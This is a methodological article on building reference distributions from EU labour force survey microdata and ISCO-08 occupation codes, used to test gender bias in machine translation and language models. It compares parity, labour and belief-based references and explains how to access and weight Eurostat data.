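# Using labour force survey microdata as the reference for testing gender bias in AI systems

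## Labour force surveys, occupation codes and the need for a reference

The English sentence "The doctor arrived late" does not specify whether the doctor is a man or a woman, but a Greek translation usually has to. The noun *giatros* is the same for both, but the article changes, so a translation system must choose between *o giatros* (a male doctor) and *i giatros* (a female doctor). Either is acceptable, so a tester can learn nothing about the system from a single masculine translation. If the tester enters a thousand different English sentences about doctors and 950 of the translations are masculine, there is a pattern, but whether it amounts to bias depends on how many masculine translations the tester had reason to expect.

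The expected number comes from a reference distribution, which is the proportions of women and men against which a tester compares a model's outputs. A parity reference assumes half women and half men in every occupation, which would mean 500 masculine doctors. A labour reference takes the proportions from employment statistics, which would mean 550 in a country where women made up 45% of doctors. It uses the women's share, which is the proportion of people employed in an occupation who are women. Testers can look up this share in published tables or calculate it from the individual records of a labour force survey.

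A reference is necessary only for gender-ambiguous inputs, which are texts or prompts that mention a worker without indicating the worker's gender. If the English sentence is "The doctor finished her shift", a tester can mark a masculine translation wrong from that sentence alone. *Assumed Identities* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the ambiguous case with a doctor, a nurse, a CEO, a secretary, a plumber and a cleaner who enter a bar. Google Translate made the doctor, the CEO and the plumber masculine in Greek and the other three feminine. Greek permits either gender for each of the six, so a tester has no correct answers to score the choices against.

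van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, define bias as "a systematic deviation in behaviour from a norm". Their own norm was that a language model should associate an occupation equally strongly with both genders, although they also checked how the model's associations lined up with US labour statistics. On that definition a claim of bias is incomplete until the tester has named the norm, and a reference distribution is a norm with numbers in it.

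### What a labour force survey records

A labour force survey samples households to find out who is working, who is looking for work and who is doing neither. The questions concern one week, called the reference week. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/2240* (2019), the employed include anyone aged 15 to 89 who worked at least one hour for pay or profit in that week, and people temporarily away from a job they still hold.

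The European Union Labour Force Survey (EU-LFS) is the largest household sample survey in Europe. According to *EU labour force survey* (2023) by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, it covers 34 countries: the EU's member states, Iceland, Norway, Switzerland and four candidate countries. It consists of national surveys that follow common rules. Each country's statistical institute designs the questionnaire, draws the sample and conducts the interviews, then sends the results in a common coding scheme to Eurostat for processing. According to a Commission text on the website EU Monitor, written when the EU had 28 members, the sample was 1.3 million people every quarter.

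For people in work, the variables in the *EULFS Database UserGuide 2019* (2019) also include professional status (such as employee or self-employed), occupation, any supervisory responsibilities, and the workplace's economic activity and number of workers. Occupation and economic activity are separate variables. A nurse in the medical room of a car factory has a health occupation in a manufacturing workplace, and a labour reference for nurses should include her.

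A doctor who runs a practice and also works in a hospital has two jobs under Eurostat's *EU LFS Explanatory notes from Q1 2021 onwards* (2021). The occupation codes in *Codebook EU-LFS 2008 yearly*, a guide by the German social science institute GESIS to the researchers' files, refer to the main job.

Statistical offices publish most of their results as tables, which they compile from microdata, the survey records of individual respondents. In the EU-LFS, each record describes one person, without a name or other direct identifier. The release that Eurostat (2024) made available to eligible researchers covers 1983 to 2023, though many countries joined after 1983. With microdata, a tester can count the women and men in any combination of occupation, country and year that the file distinguishes, including combinations missing from the published tables.

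The share of women in an occupation has to be calculated with survey weights, because respondents do not all represent the same number of people. A respondent's weight is the number of people in the population that the respondent stands for. If a file held only two nurses, a woman with a weight of 300 and a man with a weight of 100, the women's share among nurses would be 75%, not the 50% obtained by counting records. The Commission's regulation requires the weights to reflect each person's probability of selection and external population figures by sex, age group and region. It does not list occupation, so the weights bring the overall balance of women and men into line with the population, but the balance within nursing still depends on which nurses the interviewers reached.

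### ISCO-08, from one digit to four

People describe the same work in different words, so a survey needs a fixed list of occupations to sort the answers into. The EU-LFS has used ISCO-08, the 2008 International Standard Classification of Occupations, since 2011. Experts convened by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, adopted it at a meeting in December 2007. The ILO's *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007) defines a job as a set of tasks and duties that one person performs or is meant to perform, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks and duties are highly similar. ISCO-08 groups jobs by the level and field of skill they require. Who holds the job doesn't affect its code, so researchers can assign the codes first and count women and men afterwards.

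The classification has four levels, and each additional digit in a code narrows the group. *The status of implementation and plans for future revision* (Hunter, 2015) gives the number of categories at each level. The right-hand column of the table shows one branch down to nurses and midwives.

| Level | Digits | Categories | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major group | 1 | 10 | 2 Professionals |
| Sub-major group | 2 | 43 | 22 Health professionals |
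| Minor group | 3 | 130 | 222 Nursing and midwifery professionals |
| Unit group | 4 | 436 | 2221 Nursing professionals; 2222 Midwifery professionals |

The last digit separates nursing professionals from midwifery professionals by the work they do. According to the definitions reproduced in SMART Base's *International Standard Classification of Occupations 2008*, a specification for health data, nursing professionals care for people who need it because of ageing, injury, illness or other impairment, and midwifery professionals provide care before, during and after pregnancy and childbirth. The doctor in the Greek example belongs to the neighbouring minor group, 221 Medical doctors, which splits into generalists (2211) and specialists (2212).

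Minor groups differ in how many unit groups they contain. Minor group 224, paramedical practitioners, contains only one, so the fourth digit adds no detail. Minor group 226, other health professionals, combines dentists, pharmacists, physiotherapists, dieticians and several other occupations, so the women's share for 226 is an average over all of them. One everyday word can also cover two groups at different skill levels. Nursing professionals are in major group 2 and nursing associate professionals are in major group 3, and it is rarely clear from an English sentence about "the nurse" which group applies.

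The EU-LFS files for researchers give occupation to three digits, not four, so a tester who uses them works with minor groups. The codes are the same in every country, so 222 stands for the same group of occupations in the Greek records as in the French ones. This is seldom true of national classifications.

### From US tables to European microdata

Early bias tests needed none of this because they were in English, covered a few dozen occupations, and took the share of women in each from US Bureau of Labor Statistics tables. Two of the best known, WinoBias and Winogender, appeared in April 2018. Both test coreference resolution, the task of working out which person or thing a word such as "she" refers to.

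Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, built WinoBias from sentences that mention two workers and a pronoun. They took the women's shares of 40 occupations from the 2017 results of the Current Population Survey, the US labour force survey, and used them to sort the occupations into male-dominated and female-dominated ones. The shares ran from 2% for carpenters to 95% for secretaries. Linking "she" to a nurse was "pro-stereotypical", and linking "he" to a nurse was "anti-stereotypical". The three systems they tested did better on the pro-stereotypical sentences, by an average of 21.1 points in F1, an accuracy score that runs to 100. The sorting ignored how large each share was within its group, so salespeople, 48% of them women, counted as a male-dominated occupation just as carpenters did.

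Winogender, a test by Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), took account of the size of each occupation's gender imbalance. It has 720 sentences covering 60 occupations. Each sentence mentions a worker and one other person, such as a paramedic and a passenger, and comes in versions with a female, a male and a neutral pronoun. For each occupation, they measured how much more readily a system linked female pronouns than male ones to the worker, and compared this preference with the Bureau's figure for the percentage of women in the occupation. The correlation was 0.55 for a system based on hand-written rules and 0.31 for each of two systems that had learned from data. These correlations understate one part of the problem, because none of the three systems predicted a single female manager, although women were 38.5% of US managers. Rudinger and colleagues explain that a system has to make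 a yes-or-no choice in each sentence, so a moderate imbalance in the workforce can become an absolute one in the output.

Both benchmarks consist of sentences with an intended correct answer, and for Winogender 94.9% of human responses agreed with it. The researchers used the shares from labour statistics to help describe errors, not as a target, so a system with no errors would have passed whatever the shares were. With the Greek doctor there are no errors to describe, so the share itself becomes the point of comparison and its accuracy matters far more.

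The women's share for "manager" is 38.5% in Winogender and 43% in WinoBias, although both figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Winogender figures date from 2015 and the WinoBias figures from 2017, but a two-year difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The researchers probably matched the word to different categories in the Bureau's tables.

Later researchers criticised the benchmarks mainly for their narrowness. The 2025 survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* lists WinoBias's fixed set of 40 occupations and binary treatment of gender as limitations. *WinoPron* (2024) criticises Winogender's bias analysis for considering only "he" and "she" and for treating different grammatical forms of a pronoun, such as "he" and "him", as equivalent.

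The American figures are still in use. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) applied WinoBias to the Llama, Falcon and Mistral language models. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) matched 15 occupations to the Bureau's averages for 2025, some rather loosely. For example, it matched "scientist" to the whole category of life, physical and social science occupations.

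US shares are hard to defend as the reference for a test in another language, so researchers have looked for figures from places where the language is spoken. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025), a study of German machine translation, uses occupation statistics from Germany's Federal Employment Agency, which follow a German coding scheme. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) translates Basque texts into Spanish and French and compares the result with labour statistics for the Basque Country. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) covers the United States, Nigeria, Kenya and India. It mainly compares LLM output with the views of people in each country, and uses occupation statistics to check the survey of those views.

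In 2025, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues used EU-LFS microdata in a study of translation from English into French and Greek. They calculated the shares for France and Greece themselves, by minor group. The two national references were built in the same way and covered the whole range of occupations, whereas WinoBias covered 40 and Winogender 60.

Researchers who build a reference from labour force survey microdata have to make decisions that a printed table would have made for them. They first have to decide whether the make-up of the workforce is a suitable standard for the test. If it is, they need to obtain the microdata, decide who counts as employed, and compute women's share of each occupation with its margin of error. They also have to choose a country and a span of years, and assign ISCO-08 codes to the job titles in the test at a level of detail that the survey can support.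 They can then measure how far a model's outputs are from the reference and compare that distance with other researchers' findings.

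## Deciding whether labour statistics are the right yardstick

A tester first has to decide whether to compare a model with the workforce at all. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to invent a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women are 33.0% of US chief executives and 49.8% of the US population, so every model overrepresented women relative to the workforce, the population and a 50% parity reference. If a model had instead made 40% of the characters women, a tester would report a bias towards women using the labour reference but against them using the parity reference.

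Each candidate reference answers a different question:

| Reference | Where the numbers come from | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Parity reference | A principle | Does the model produce women and men equally often? |
| Labour reference | Employment statistics | Do the model's outputs have the same gender balance as the workforce? |
| Beliefs | Surveys and ratings of occupations | Do the outputs match what people think about who does the job? |

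Zheng and colleagues prefer the resident population as the reference. For gender, that reference is almost the same as parity. The choice between the two matters mainly for attributes such as religion and ethnicity, where group sizes differ greatly.

### How beliefs differ from the workforce

Psychologists collect beliefs about occupations to study how readers picture the people in a text. In one large study, researchers asked participants to estimate the real percentages of women and men in 422 occupations and social roles, whatever their views on gender equality. In *True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms*, Garnham, Doehren and Gygax (2015) satisfactorily matched 205 of these roles to real figures, mostly from UK government sources, and compared the figures with the estimates.

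The same researchers reviewed the comparison a year later. Gygax, Garnham and Doehren (2016), in *What Do True Gender Ratios and Stereotype Norms Really Tell Us?*, report a correlation of 0.849 between estimates and real ratios, and the two averages differed by only 0.02. People were good at ranking occupations, but their estimates were too moderate. The line that best fits the data is:

estimated ratio = 0.242 + 0.479 × real ratio

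For a role where 90% of workers are one gender, this predicts an average estimate of about 70%. Part of the flattening may come from the official figures, which apparently gave a ratio of 0 or 1 when an occupation had few women or few men. Without those occupations the slope rose to 0.564, still far from 1. A model whose outputs matched these beliefs would therefore understate how segregated the workforce is.

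The result also depends on what the survey asks. In *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Farkas and Németh (2020) asked 1,000 Hungarian adults to rate how masculine or feminine 100 occupations were on a scale from 1 to 6. Only 20% of respondents said they based their ratings on the proportion of women and men in the job. Most of the others considered the personality traits or physical abilities it requires. Carpenters were rated 98% masculine on this scale, but that figure is a summary of attitudes, not an estimate of the share of carpenters who are men.

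People's beliefs about the gender ratio in an occupation can agree with the real ratio because the two share a cause. Gygax and colleagues give the example of mathematics. If many people think women are worse at it, fewer women may choose it as a career, and people may also guess that few mathematicians are women.

Beliefs are therefore hard to defend as a standard of fairness, but they can help to explain a model's behaviour. Farkas and Németh used Google Translate to translate sentences about the 100 occupations in their survey from Hungarian, which has no gendered pronouns, into English. Its choice of pronoun went against majority opinion for 20% of the occupations and against the majority in the Hungarian workforce for 30%. They attribute this to translation systems learning from texts, which contain people's perceptions of occupations rather than the occupations' actual make-up.

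### Normative correctness and predictive accuracy

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues call closeness to a parity reference "normative correctness" and closeness to a labour reference "predictive accuracy". They credit the distinction to Deery and Bailey's *The Bias Dilemma* (2022), but that paper uses the terms "normative correctness" and "descriptive accuracy", and the latter means something different from "predictive accuracy".

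Deery and Bailey call a system normatively correct if its outputs reflect some view of how the world ought to be, and descriptively accurate if it captures how things are in the respect that matters for its task. They give the example of a camera, which should be descriptively accurate because one that blurred out anything morally objectionable would be useless for identifying a robber. For language models, descriptive accuracy mainly means reflecting how people use language. A model that had learned from texts in which almost every engineer is a man could be descriptively accurate by reproducing those texts faithfully, but it would do badly when tested against labour statistics in a country where a quarter of engineers are women.

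Deery and Bailey describe a dilemma that arises when a model's outputs are biased because they are descriptively accurate. Leaving the bias in place may spread it, but removing it may hide useful information. They discuss an image search for "CEO". In 2018 women led 5% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, and Google changed its results to show a higher proportion of women. Results showing almost only men could have served as evidence of the disparity, which the new results made harder to see. Deery and Bailey doubt that the search results were accurate enough for the dilemma to apply here, and they think each application requires weighing the benefits and drawbacks separately.

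This argument is weak for gender-ambiguous translation. Unlike a page of images, which shows a distribution, a translated sentence describes one doctor. A reader who sees "he" learns nothing about how many doctors are women and may wrongly conclude that this doctor is a man. Deery and Bailey also argue that a translation must be faithful to its source, even when the source is sexist. But faithfulness can't settle the doctor's gender when the source leaves it open, so using a labour reference for translation needs another justification.

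Below, "predictive accuracy" means closeness to the labour reference across many outputs, as it does for Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues. The name is slightly misleading, because it suggests guessing each worker's gender correctly. Suppose that 90% of the nurses in a set of texts are women, but the sentences don't reveal which ones. A system that always chose the feminine would be right 90% of the time. A system that chose it at random for 90% of the sentences would match the labour reference exactly, but would be right only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The system that guesses individual genders best is therefore more one-sided than the workforce.

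### For and against the labour reference

The main argument for using labour statistics as the reference is that they distinguish a model that repeats an existing inequality from one that enlarges it. Suppose women make up 30% of workers in an occupation, and one model produces women 30% of the time while another does so 5% of the time. Measured against parity, both models fall short, by 20 and 45 points. Only the labour reference shows that the first model matches the existing imbalance and the second makes it much larger.

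Farkas and Németh build their definition of bias on this idea. They reject the 50:50 standard because most occupations are not evenly split, and define machine bias as "an amplification of existing occupational gender segregation". Google Translate gave one pronoun per sentence, so they compared it with the best possible translator that also gives only one, which they called optimal. If 60% of an occupation's workers are women, this translator writes "she" and receives 40 error points for the men it leaves out. A translator that writes "he" receives 60. The bias score is the extra error divided by the unavoidable error:

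B = (60 − 40) / 40 = 0.5

They applied this to 742 occupations, using the 2011 Hungarian census and US labour statistics for the same year. By the Hungarian figures, 35% of occupations received the wrong pronoun, and 77% of those errors were "he" for an occupation where most workers were women. By the US figures, which covered fewer occupations, 44% were wrong.

However, a translator that always writes "she" for an occupation with 60% women scores zero, even though its output is 100% women, which is amplification by the study's own definition. Allowing this was reasonable for a system that gave one answer to one fixed sentence, but a tester who enters many different sentences about the same occupation can apply a stricter standard. When Farkas and Németh (2022) published the study in a journal, they changed "optimal" in the title to "real-world oriented", which better describes a translator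 that follows the workforce.

#### Does matching an unequal workforce help to preserve it?

Zheng and colleagues point out that the make-up of an occupation results from education, barriers to entry and promotion, personnel practices and discrimination. Even precise statistics on that make-up may not be a reason to reproduce it.

Reproducing it could also do harm. Deery and Bailey describe two ways a model can amplify a bias. Its outputs can reach many more people than expressed the bias in the training texts, and those people may then write texts that later models learn from. Gygax and colleagues describe a study in which adolescents aged 12 to 17 rated whether men or women would succeed in 15 occupations. Their ratings followed the proportions of men and women that people believe work in those occupations. *Stimulus Selection Based on Gender Ratios* similarly found that roles with a skewed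 gender ratio evoked beliefs about which gender the role is appropriate for. The harm is plausible, but these studies don't show how large it is, because neither exposed people to the outputs of an AI system.

The reply to this objection is that comparing a model's outputs with labour statistics does not imply that they should match. Zheng and colleagues distinguish a comparator, which is any distribution a tester measures outputs against, from a target, which is one the outputs ought to match. A tester can use labour statistics as a comparator, to find out whether a model exaggerates the workforce's gender imbalance, and still want its outputs to be closer to parity than the workforce is. But if a developer trains a model to minimise its distance from the labour statistics, the comparator has become a target and the objection applies in full.

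#### What does an employment rate say about one person?

Deery and Bailey quote an example from the philosopher Rima Basu. In a place with a history of discrimination, someone's skin colour may be good evidence that they are a member of staff, but it is still wrong to assume so. A woman who works as a plumber could likewise object to a translated letter that refers to her as a man, because the fact that most plumbers are men doesn't justify the mistake.

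In a test, no single output is an error, because the sentences are about nobody in particular. This reasoning is weaker in everyday use, where an ambiguous sentence often refers to a real person. The system in the nurse example matched the workforce perfectly and still got the gender of 18% of the nurses wrong, and a system that followed a parity reference would get half of them wrong. Offering both forms avoids the guess. Google Translate began doing this for some languages in 2018, but Farkas and Németh found in 2020 that it did so only for single sentences and still chose one pronoun when translating whole documents.

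### Scoring models against both references

Since each reference is used to answer a separate question, a tester can report results against both. Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023) did so in an early study, *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*. They took lists of occupations, with the percentages of women and men in each, from the statistics agencies of France, Norway, the UK and the US. The US figures come from the Current Population Survey rather than a census. The lists ranged from 235 occupations for France to 3,325 for the UK.

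They tested ten models that can fill in a missing word in a sentence: four English, four Norwegian and two French. They wrote template sentences that link an occupation to one of 28 gendered words or phrases, such as "she", "the uncle" or "the sisters". They then hid the gendered word, recorded the probability each model gave it, and averaged the probabilities into a female and a male score for each occupation.

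An occupation counted as balanced if women and men each made up between 45% and 55%. The normative score is the percentage of occupations that the model treated as balanced. The descriptive score is the percentage that the model placed in the same class (mostly women, mostly men, or balanced) as the official statistics did. The table shows the results for the English models on the UK data. The last three columns show how much each type of occupation contributed to the descriptive score.

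| Model | Normative score | Descriptive score | From occupations with mostly women | From occupations with mostly men | From balanced occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 18.05 | 35.33 | 33.02 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| BERT large | 13.73 | 40.43 | 31.63 | 7.56 | 1.23 |
| RoBERTa base | 0.15 | 34.56 | 34.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RoBERTa large | 0.00 | 34.56 | 34.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both RoBERTa models' descriptive scores came entirely from occupations in which most workers are women, as one would expect from a model that assigns the female words to almost every occupation. Such a model's score would be the percentage of occupations on the list that are mostly female, which would also explain why the two versions have identical scores. That score would require no information about the workforce, yet it is within a point of BERT base's and within six points of BERT large's. The two French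 models had the opposite pattern, with descriptive scores of 34.10 and 37.08 that came entirely from male-dominated occupations.

The breakdown makes it hard to accept Touileb and colleagues' view that most of the descriptive scores are adequate. A tester who uses such a score should also calculate what a model would get by always giving the same answer.

Using three classes also hides differences within a class. If an occupation is 56% women and a model's output for it is 99% women, both count as "mostly women", so the score can't detect the exaggeration that a labour reference is good for revealing. Later measures such as GRAPE compare the proportions directly.

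### Which reference fits which use

The choice of reference should depend on what the system is for. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), a review of 37 fairness benchmarks, sorts them into descriptive, normative and correlation benchmarks. It argues that benchmark makers should state which type they have made, because a normative benchmark depends on a value that they need to state. The type is not always obvious; the review classed a test of gender bias in reference letters as normative, but acknowledged that the test doesn't fully specify what the letters should be like.

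#### Translation

For translation, labour statistics are a good main yardstick, with parity reported alongside them. Many translated texts are about real workers, and testers want to know whether the system makes occupations look more segregated than they are. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues report both comparisons for this reason. The comparison with parity measures how one-sided the translations are, and the labour figures help show how much of that the workforce could account for.

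Using labour statistics as the reference also requires choosing a country. Farkas and Németh used both Hungarian and US statistics because the system could have learned its associations from texts written in either society.

#### Stories about unnamed workers

When a user asks for a story about a surgeon, there is no real surgeon whose gender the model could get wrong. Zheng and colleagues argue that the concern in such cases is who gets to appear in the role at all. A character can be a convincing surgeon without sharing the gender of most surgeons. On this view, the default reference should be parity or the resident population, and using labour statistics requires a stated purpose, such as historical reconstruction.

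Their argument assumes, as they acknowledge, that everyone who lives in a society has an equal claim to appear in stories set there. Someone who thinks fiction should resemble actual workplaces can reject this premise, but would then have to defend realism as the aim, because labour statistics don't show that fiction should be realistic. For gender, parity is the simpler reference, since women and men each make up about half the population.

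#### Simulated populations

Researchers sometimes use language models to simulate survey respondents or workers in place of real ones. Labour statistics can then be the target the simulation should match, as well as a point of comparison. If 90% of real nurses are women but half of the simulated nurses are men, any result that differs between women and men will be wrong for nurses as a group.

*Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compared AI-generated personas in 41 occupations with US labour statistics. It stresses that these statistics are not a normative standard and that departing from them is not automatically harmful. When the aim is to simulate the workforce, though, a departure is an error whether or not it harms anyone. The reference has to describe the population the researcher wants to simulate, so employment statistics would be wrong for a sample of all adults, many of whom have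 no job.

#### Ranking job applicants

None of the references fits a system that ranks real applicants, each with their own qualifications. The test has to establish whether the system would have treated an applicant differently if only their gender had been different, and a reference distribution can't show that.

Suppose a program shortlists nine women and one man for a nursing job in a country where 90% of nurses are women. The shortlist matches the labour reference, but the program could have produced it either by judging everyone fairly or by marking down every man, with one good enough to get through anyway. Under a parity reference, the shortlist would need five men, regardless of who applied or how qualified they were. A reference based on people's beliefs would build into the test the prejudices it is meant to detect.

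Zheng and colleagues reach the same limit starting from the usual fairness criteria for hiring. Those criteria compare decisions about real people whose gender is part of the input, so they can't supply a target for invented characters.

The better method is to give the system applications that are identical except for the applicant's gender. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) use a version of this method in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, with 697 scenarios, 150 of them about hiring, in which two equally qualified candidates come from different demographic groups. They asked six models who was likely to be picked and who should be picked. Statistics about real outcomes are relevant to the first question. The researchers judge answers to the second by the standard of equal treatment, though they note that some theories of justice would favour the disadvantaged candidate when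 qualifications are equal.

They also found that when choosing between identical candidates, all six models favoured whichever came first, so the tester has to present each pair in both orders. Most of their pairs differ in several attributes at once, such as race, gender and age, but a test of gender bias alone needs pairs that differ only in gender.

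## Obtaining the data and deciding who is counted

Eurostat provides EU-LFS figures in three forms, which differ in how finely they divide occupations and in who may use them.

| Form | Occupational detail | Who can get it | What a tester can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free online tables | Two digits at most | Anyone | Check the broad pattern, such as the women's share of all health professionals |
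| Tailor-made extraction | Usually up to three digits | Anyone, on request | Get women's shares by minor group for a population fixed in advance |
| Scientific use files | Three digits from 2011, in most countries | Researchers at recognised organisations | Compute shares for any population the variables can define, and estimate their margins of error |

### Published tables and extractions

The free tables require no application, but they classify occupations only to two digits, which is too coarse for most tests. Sub-major group 22, health professionals, contains both doctors and nurses, so a two-digit reference gives both the same share of women. If a translation system made every doctor masculine and every nurse feminine, its average for the whole group could still match the reference.

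Some free tables also leave out workers a tester may want to count. *Employees by sex, age and occupation*, a Eurostat table republished on the website of the European Institute for Gender Equality (EIGE), covers 1983 to 2023 but excludes the self-employed.

An extraction is a table that Eurostat compiles to order. According to Eurostat's *Information on data*, users request one through the user support page and then fill in a form specifying the table. The stated conditions do not include research status, so this is probably the easiest way for a company to get detailed figures. Eurostat usually releases occupation at the one-, two- or three-digit level, according to its *EU Labour Force Survey Database User Guide* (2024).

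Eurostat rejects a request if more than 70% of the table's cells would fall below its reliability limit, and it blanks any such cells in the tables it supplies. A table of women and men in 130 minor groups has 260 cells, so as many as 182 could be blank. Blanks are most likely in the most segregated occupations. If a country has very few female electricians, the cell for women may be blank while the cell for men is reliable. The tester then can't calculate the share of women in an occupation that belongs in any test of gender bias. For Spain and Sweden, Eurostat also makes small random changes to the figures it extracts, so the figures may not add up or match published totals.

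### National sources

National statistics are useful when they offer more detailed occupation categories, newer data or easier access. In the UK, the official Nomis website publishes employment by sex under SOC 2020, the national classification, which has 412 unit groups. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the percentage of women in several hundred occupations every year from the Current Population Survey, whose microdata anyone can download. Both sources suit tests in English, but a tester who wants to compare the results with those for France or Greece must first convert the codes to ISCO-08. A UK reference for recent years has to come from national figures because the EU-LFS has no UK data after the third quarter of 2020.

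The Greek records in the EU-LFS come from the Hellenic Statistical Authority. A tester can check calculations against the authority's own labour force tables, but those tables aren't independent evidence about the workforce.

Who can access national microdata varies by country. *Labour Force Survey 2025* (2026), from the French statistical institute INSEE, describes anonymised files that researchers obtain through the Quételet-Progedo data network. Others can request the same files from INSEE, so a company may be able to get them too. Istat, the Italian institute, offers free downloads of public use files for 2008 to 2013, but restricts its research files to academic and institutional researchers whose projects it has evaluated. Statistics Austria limits its survey files to scientific, non-commercial use and forbids users to pass them on.

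### Applying for the scientific use files

The scientific use files are free, but Eurostat must recognise an organisation before its researchers can apply for them. According to Eurostat's *How to apply for microdata access?* (2024), recognition takes around four weeks and approval of a research proposal around eight, so an organisation that is not yet recognised should allow at least three months.

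An organisation applies for recognition only once. It must have research as one of its main activities, as a university does, or be a research department within another kind of organisation, such as a bank. It must also show that it publishes research, reaches its scientific conclusions independently and can keep the data secure. Someone with authority to commit the whole organisation then signs a confidentiality undertaking. Organisations outside Europe can also apply, though some sign a different version of the undertaking.

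The research proposal names the researchers, the datasets and the period of access. The researchers must normally be employees of the organisation or doctoral students supervised by an employee, because the organisation must be able to discipline anyone who misuses the data. Each researcher signs a confidentiality declaration. Eurostat then consults the national statistical authorities, usually for four weeks. If it approves the proposal, the researchers can download the files from a secure platform.

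When the access period ends, the researchers must destroy the files and any confidential data derived from them, and give Eurostat references to their results. Eurostat advises applicants to allow for the time publication takes when they choose the end date. A reviewer may, for example, ask for the shares to be recalculated without the self-employed, and the researchers cannot do this after destroying the files.

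#### What this means for a company

A company's research department could meet these conditions if it publishes its work and is free to reach its own conclusions. The greater obstacle is that Eurostat grants access only for scientific purposes. A bias study intended for publication could reasonably count as scientific, but a routine check before a product launch probably would not.

A company can avoid the problem by using shares that university researchers have computed and published. The duty to destroy data applies to confidential material, so researchers can keep and circulate a table of shares that meets Eurostat's publication thresholds. This is a good reason to publish the whole table with their test results. If the company's staff want to work directly with the records in a joint project, the company needs its own recognition.

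### What the files contain

Eurostat's release of 11 December 2024 contains data up to 2023. Eurostat normally adds each year's data in a new release at the end of the following year, so data for 2024 were due at the end of 2025 and data for 2025 at the end of 2026. Applicants should ask for the newest release and its user guide. The February 2024 guide describes the anonymisation of data up to 2022, and the December 2024 release has its own edition of the guide.

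The files cover 31 countries, including the UK until 2020, but exclude the candidate countries that take part in the survey, such as Serbia and Türkiye. According to Eurostat, the data for Cyprus cover only the areas that the government controls, and those for France have included overseas departments such as Guadeloupe since 2014.

#### How Eurostat coarsens occupation

National institutes send Eurostat four-digit occupation codes. To protect respondents' identities, Eurostat cuts the codes to three digits in the scientific use files, and further for three countries:

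| Country | Digits in the files | Consequence for a tester |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria and Slovenia | 2 | Doctors and nurses have the same code |
| Malta | 1 | All professionals, including doctors, teachers and lawyers, have the same code |
| Other countries | 3 | Doctors and nurses have separate codes, but nurses and midwives do not |

These files therefore cannot provide a three-digit reference for Bulgaria, Slovenia and Malta. A tester could request an extraction instead, since these cuts come from the rules for scientific use files, but small samples may leave many cells blank.

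Records for years before 2011 use the previous classification, ISCO-88.

Anonymisation also affects other variables. Eurostat puts self-employed people with and without employees in one category, so a tester can't separate business owners who employ staff from freelancers. It reduces economic activity to broad sections such as manufacturing or construction. It also removes the variables that describe how each country drew its sample, which makes margins of error harder to calculate. For Germany, the files since 2005 contain only about 70% of the sample.

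### Yearly and quarterly files

For most countries and recent years, a tester can choose between one yearly file and four quarterly files. The quarterly files contain the variables that countries collect throughout the year from the full sample, including sex, age, employment status, occupation and usual working hours. The yearly file adds variables that countries need to collect only once a year, such as whether an employee supervises others.

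Countries may ask the yearly questions of only part of the sample, called a subsample, and the yearly file then has usable answers only for those people. Eurostat notes that these subsamples are usually smaller than the sample for a single quarter. France, Spain, the Netherlands and Norway have used them since 2006, and Greece, Ireland, Malta and Portugal since 2021. Several other countries, including Belgium, Czechia, Finland and Switzerland, adopted them between those years.

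Yearly files can differ greatly in size between countries. GESIS's *Codebook EU-LFS 2022 yearly* (2024) lists 512,873 records for Italy, whose yearly file combines all four quarterly samples. France has a larger population but only 68,110 records, and Greece has 29,263. These totals include children and adults without jobs. If 40% of the Greek records belonged to people in work, the 130 minor groups would average only 90 respondents each.

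A tester also has to leave out the records that have no yearly weight, about 286,000 of the 2.96 million in the yearly file for 2022. Most of them probably belong to household members who answered a short questionnaire, which doesn't ask about occupation.

The quarterly files contain everything needed to calculate a women's share, so the tester can use all four and avoid the subsample. The tester adds up the weighted numbers over the four quarters before calculating the share. Eurostat (2025) uses averages of four quarters for its annual tables whenever it can, because their sampling errors are smaller than, or in rare cases equal to, those of yearly results.

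Countries interview the same people in several quarters, so four quarterly files contain fewer than four times as many people as one. EU rules in force since 2021 require an overlap of at least 50% between consecutive quarters, before allowing for people who drop out. A second interview with the same nurse adds less information than an interview with a different nurse, so the tester should not treat every record as a new person when calculating a margin of error. The tester also can't identify the repeated interviews, because Eurostat removes the information needed to follow a person between quarters.

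In a few cases, testers can't choose between the quarterly and yearly files. Germany has no quarterly data for 2020, while Iceland in 2021 and the UK in 2020 have only quarterly data. A tester who needs a yearly variable, such as supervisory responsibilities, has to use the yearly file.

### Choosing the population

The women's share of an occupation depends on who counts as working in it. Suppose a country has 60,000 doctors who are employees, 36,000 of them women, and 40,000 who are self-employed, 12,000 of them women. Women are then 60% of the employees but 48% of all the doctors. If a model's output for doctors were 54% feminine, a tester would find too few women compared with employees but too many compared with all doctors.

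The reference population should usually be everyone in employment, because a sentence such as "The doctor arrived late" doesn't show whether the doctor draws a salary or runs a practice. In the EU-LFS, the employed also include unpaid family workers, such as someone who helps on a relative's farm, and there is no strong reason to exclude them. Employees alone are the better population if the texts are about staff, as in a set of employment contracts.

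#### People on leave

The treatment of leave also affects how many women are counted as employed. Under the rules Eurostat has applied since 2021, people on maternity or paternity leave count as employed. People on parental leave count as employed only if they receive income or benefits linked to the job or expect the leave to last three months or less.

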